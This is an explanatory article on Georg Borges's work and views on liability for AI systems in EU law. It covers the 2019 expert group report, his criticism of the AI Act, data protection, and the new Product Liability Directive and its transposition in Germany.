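From 2018 to 2020 Borges belonged to the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies. One part of the group dealt with the existing Product Liability Directive, and the second, which included Borges, dealt with new technologies. The second part's 2019 report is a collective work, so its recommendations are not necessarily his.

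The report's main recommendation, as the law firm Fieldfisher summarises it, is strict liability for the person in control of an AI system that is permissible but carries an increased risk of harm to others. Robots in public spaces are one example, and a passer-by harmed by one would have a claim. The group also recognised that a firm in the background, such as one that continuously supplies data and updates, may have more control than the person using the machine, in which case the firm should be strictly liable instead. This resembles Borges's control test, but the group limited strict liability for operators to technologies with an increased risk.

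For other systems, the report by the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies relies on duties of care. Users should choose, monitor and maintain their systems properly. They should also be liable for a machine where they would have been liable for a human assistant doing the same task. Producers should be liable even for defects that arise after the sale, for example through an update. The group also wanted systems to record what they do where appropriate. If the records are missing or the operator withholds them, the burden of proof should shift in favour of the injured person. This may be the most useful recommendation for a victim who cannot inspect the software. The group saw no need to give machines legal personality.

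From 2022 to 2025, Borges sat on a second Commission group, on data sharing between businesses, according to his May 2026 slides (Borges, 2026). The group worked on model contract terms for the EU's Data Act, which gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A factory can use this right, for instance, to let an independent repair firm see a machine's operating data.

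Borges has also taught abroad. Juridicum's *Gastprofessor Georg Borges* (2020) announces his course at the University of Vienna on a legal framework for AI, scheduled for 7 to 24 July 2020. He has been a Distinguished Visiting Professor at the University of Johannesburg since 2023 and a visiting professor at Keio University in Tokyo since September 2024.

### Legal certainty, the AI Act and data protection

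Borges has long argued that unclear law holds technology back. In 2019, when his university, Universität des Saarlandes, launched its master's degree in IT and law, he said in the announcement that autonomous cars would not catch on and networked industry would not advance while legal questions remained open, because the liability risks were too high.

The argument is plausible for a manufacturer deciding whether to sell a product that might injure people. In his September 2025 slides, *The legal framework for AI in the European Union*, Borges cites a survey by the testing association TÜV-Verband in which 90 percent of companies wanted legal rules on liability for the use of AI. The survey does not show that companies hold back without such rules. Clear law may help, but the history of driverless taxis suggests that other things, such as investment and working technology, matter more. Germany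 passed a national law on autonomous driving in 2021, yet driverless taxis first became common in American and Chinese cities, even though the United States had no comparable federal law at the time.

Borges does not think the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has provided that certainty. In December 2023, just after negotiators reached a political agreement on it, he called it one building block of the legal framework for AI, not a comprehensive one. By 2025 he described it as a product safety law with some additions. It bans certain practices, requires labels on deepfakes and some other AI content, and gives people a few individual rights. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Borges estimates that these make up only 1 to 5 percent of all AI systems.

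In his view, the Act leaves out liability and automated decisions, such as a bank's answer to a loan application or an insurer's offer of health cover. Under the Act, a rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation of the part AI played. But that right does not determine when a bank may leave the decision to a machine, which data protection law regulates only in part.

Borges also criticises how the Act assigns roles. A firm that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, and if it departs from them it may become the provider, with all the duties this brings. A company that buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to sort job applications, for example, may take on these duties without noticing. Borges considers this an obstacle to innovation, and thinks the complexity of the rules creates very high costs and a great deal of legal uncertainty. He thinks the Act's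 biggest advantage is that it provides a basis for technical standards.

His slides give August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting dates for the high-risk rules. The EU has since postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", so firms have more time to prepare.

European data protection law generally requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data, even if no harm is foreseeable. Borges would weaken this advance protection and focus on how dangerous the processing is. He considers it excessive to treat the first name of someone's partner as sensitive data because it may indicate sexual orientation. He also sees a contradiction in recent legislation, since the EU's planned health data space required the registration of patients' electronic records and opened them to research.

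His 2025 slides apply a similar approach to a self-driving car that films the street. Borges does not regard this as processing personal data if the car uses the pictures only to steer. Even if it were, he thinks the driver's interest in controlling the vehicle would justify it. He would also let the manufacturer receive recordings to improve the driving software, but not to send the driver personalised advertising.

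The danger may not be visible when a firm collects the data. The partner's name is harmless in most places but can endanger a gay official in a hostile town. Street recordings that a manufacturer keeps for research could later help somebody follow a particular person. A rule based on danger would therefore need strong limits on later uses, or it would protect people only after the risk had become obvious.

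### The two EU directives

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove. According to Meyer and Krumm (2025), it aimed to help people harmed by high-risk systems through duties to disclose evidence and presumptions that the defendant could rebut. It would not have helped the passer-by in the example, because nobody had been careless. The Commission abandoned the proposal in February 2025.

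Borges explained the plan in *Liability for AI Systems Under Current and Future Law* (Borges, 2023). A Universität Münster colloquium programme also lists him as a speaker on operator liability, in a discussion of both proposals. His overall view of the proposals is unconfirmed, but neither directive introduced the strict liability for operators he had called for. In September 2025, he still listed liability first among the issues the AI Act leaves unresolved.

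The new Product Liability Directive became law in October 2024. Ebert (2025) notes in *EU Product Liability Directive* that the directive treats software as a product, which settles an old dispute, and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A robot sold before then stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030.

For the passer-by, the most important changes concern proof. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), manufacturers also become liable for faulty or missing updates. The medical technology association BVMed (2026) explains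 that the German reform removes the upper limit on a manufacturer's liability and lets people whose health suffers only later bring claims for up to 25 years after the product came onto the market. It fears a significant rise in mass claims.

The injured person's claim still requires a defect, proved or presumed. If the manufacturer shows that its robot was as safe as the public could expect, she cannot recover from the manufacturer, and the directive gives her no claim against the parcel company merely for operating the robot.

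Germany must adopt the new rules by 9 December 2026. The government published a first draft in September 2025, and *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* (van Hövell, 2026) still referred to a government draft in June 2026. As of 5 December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether parliament has since passed it. If Germany misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer. German courts would have to apply the existing Product Liability Act and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.
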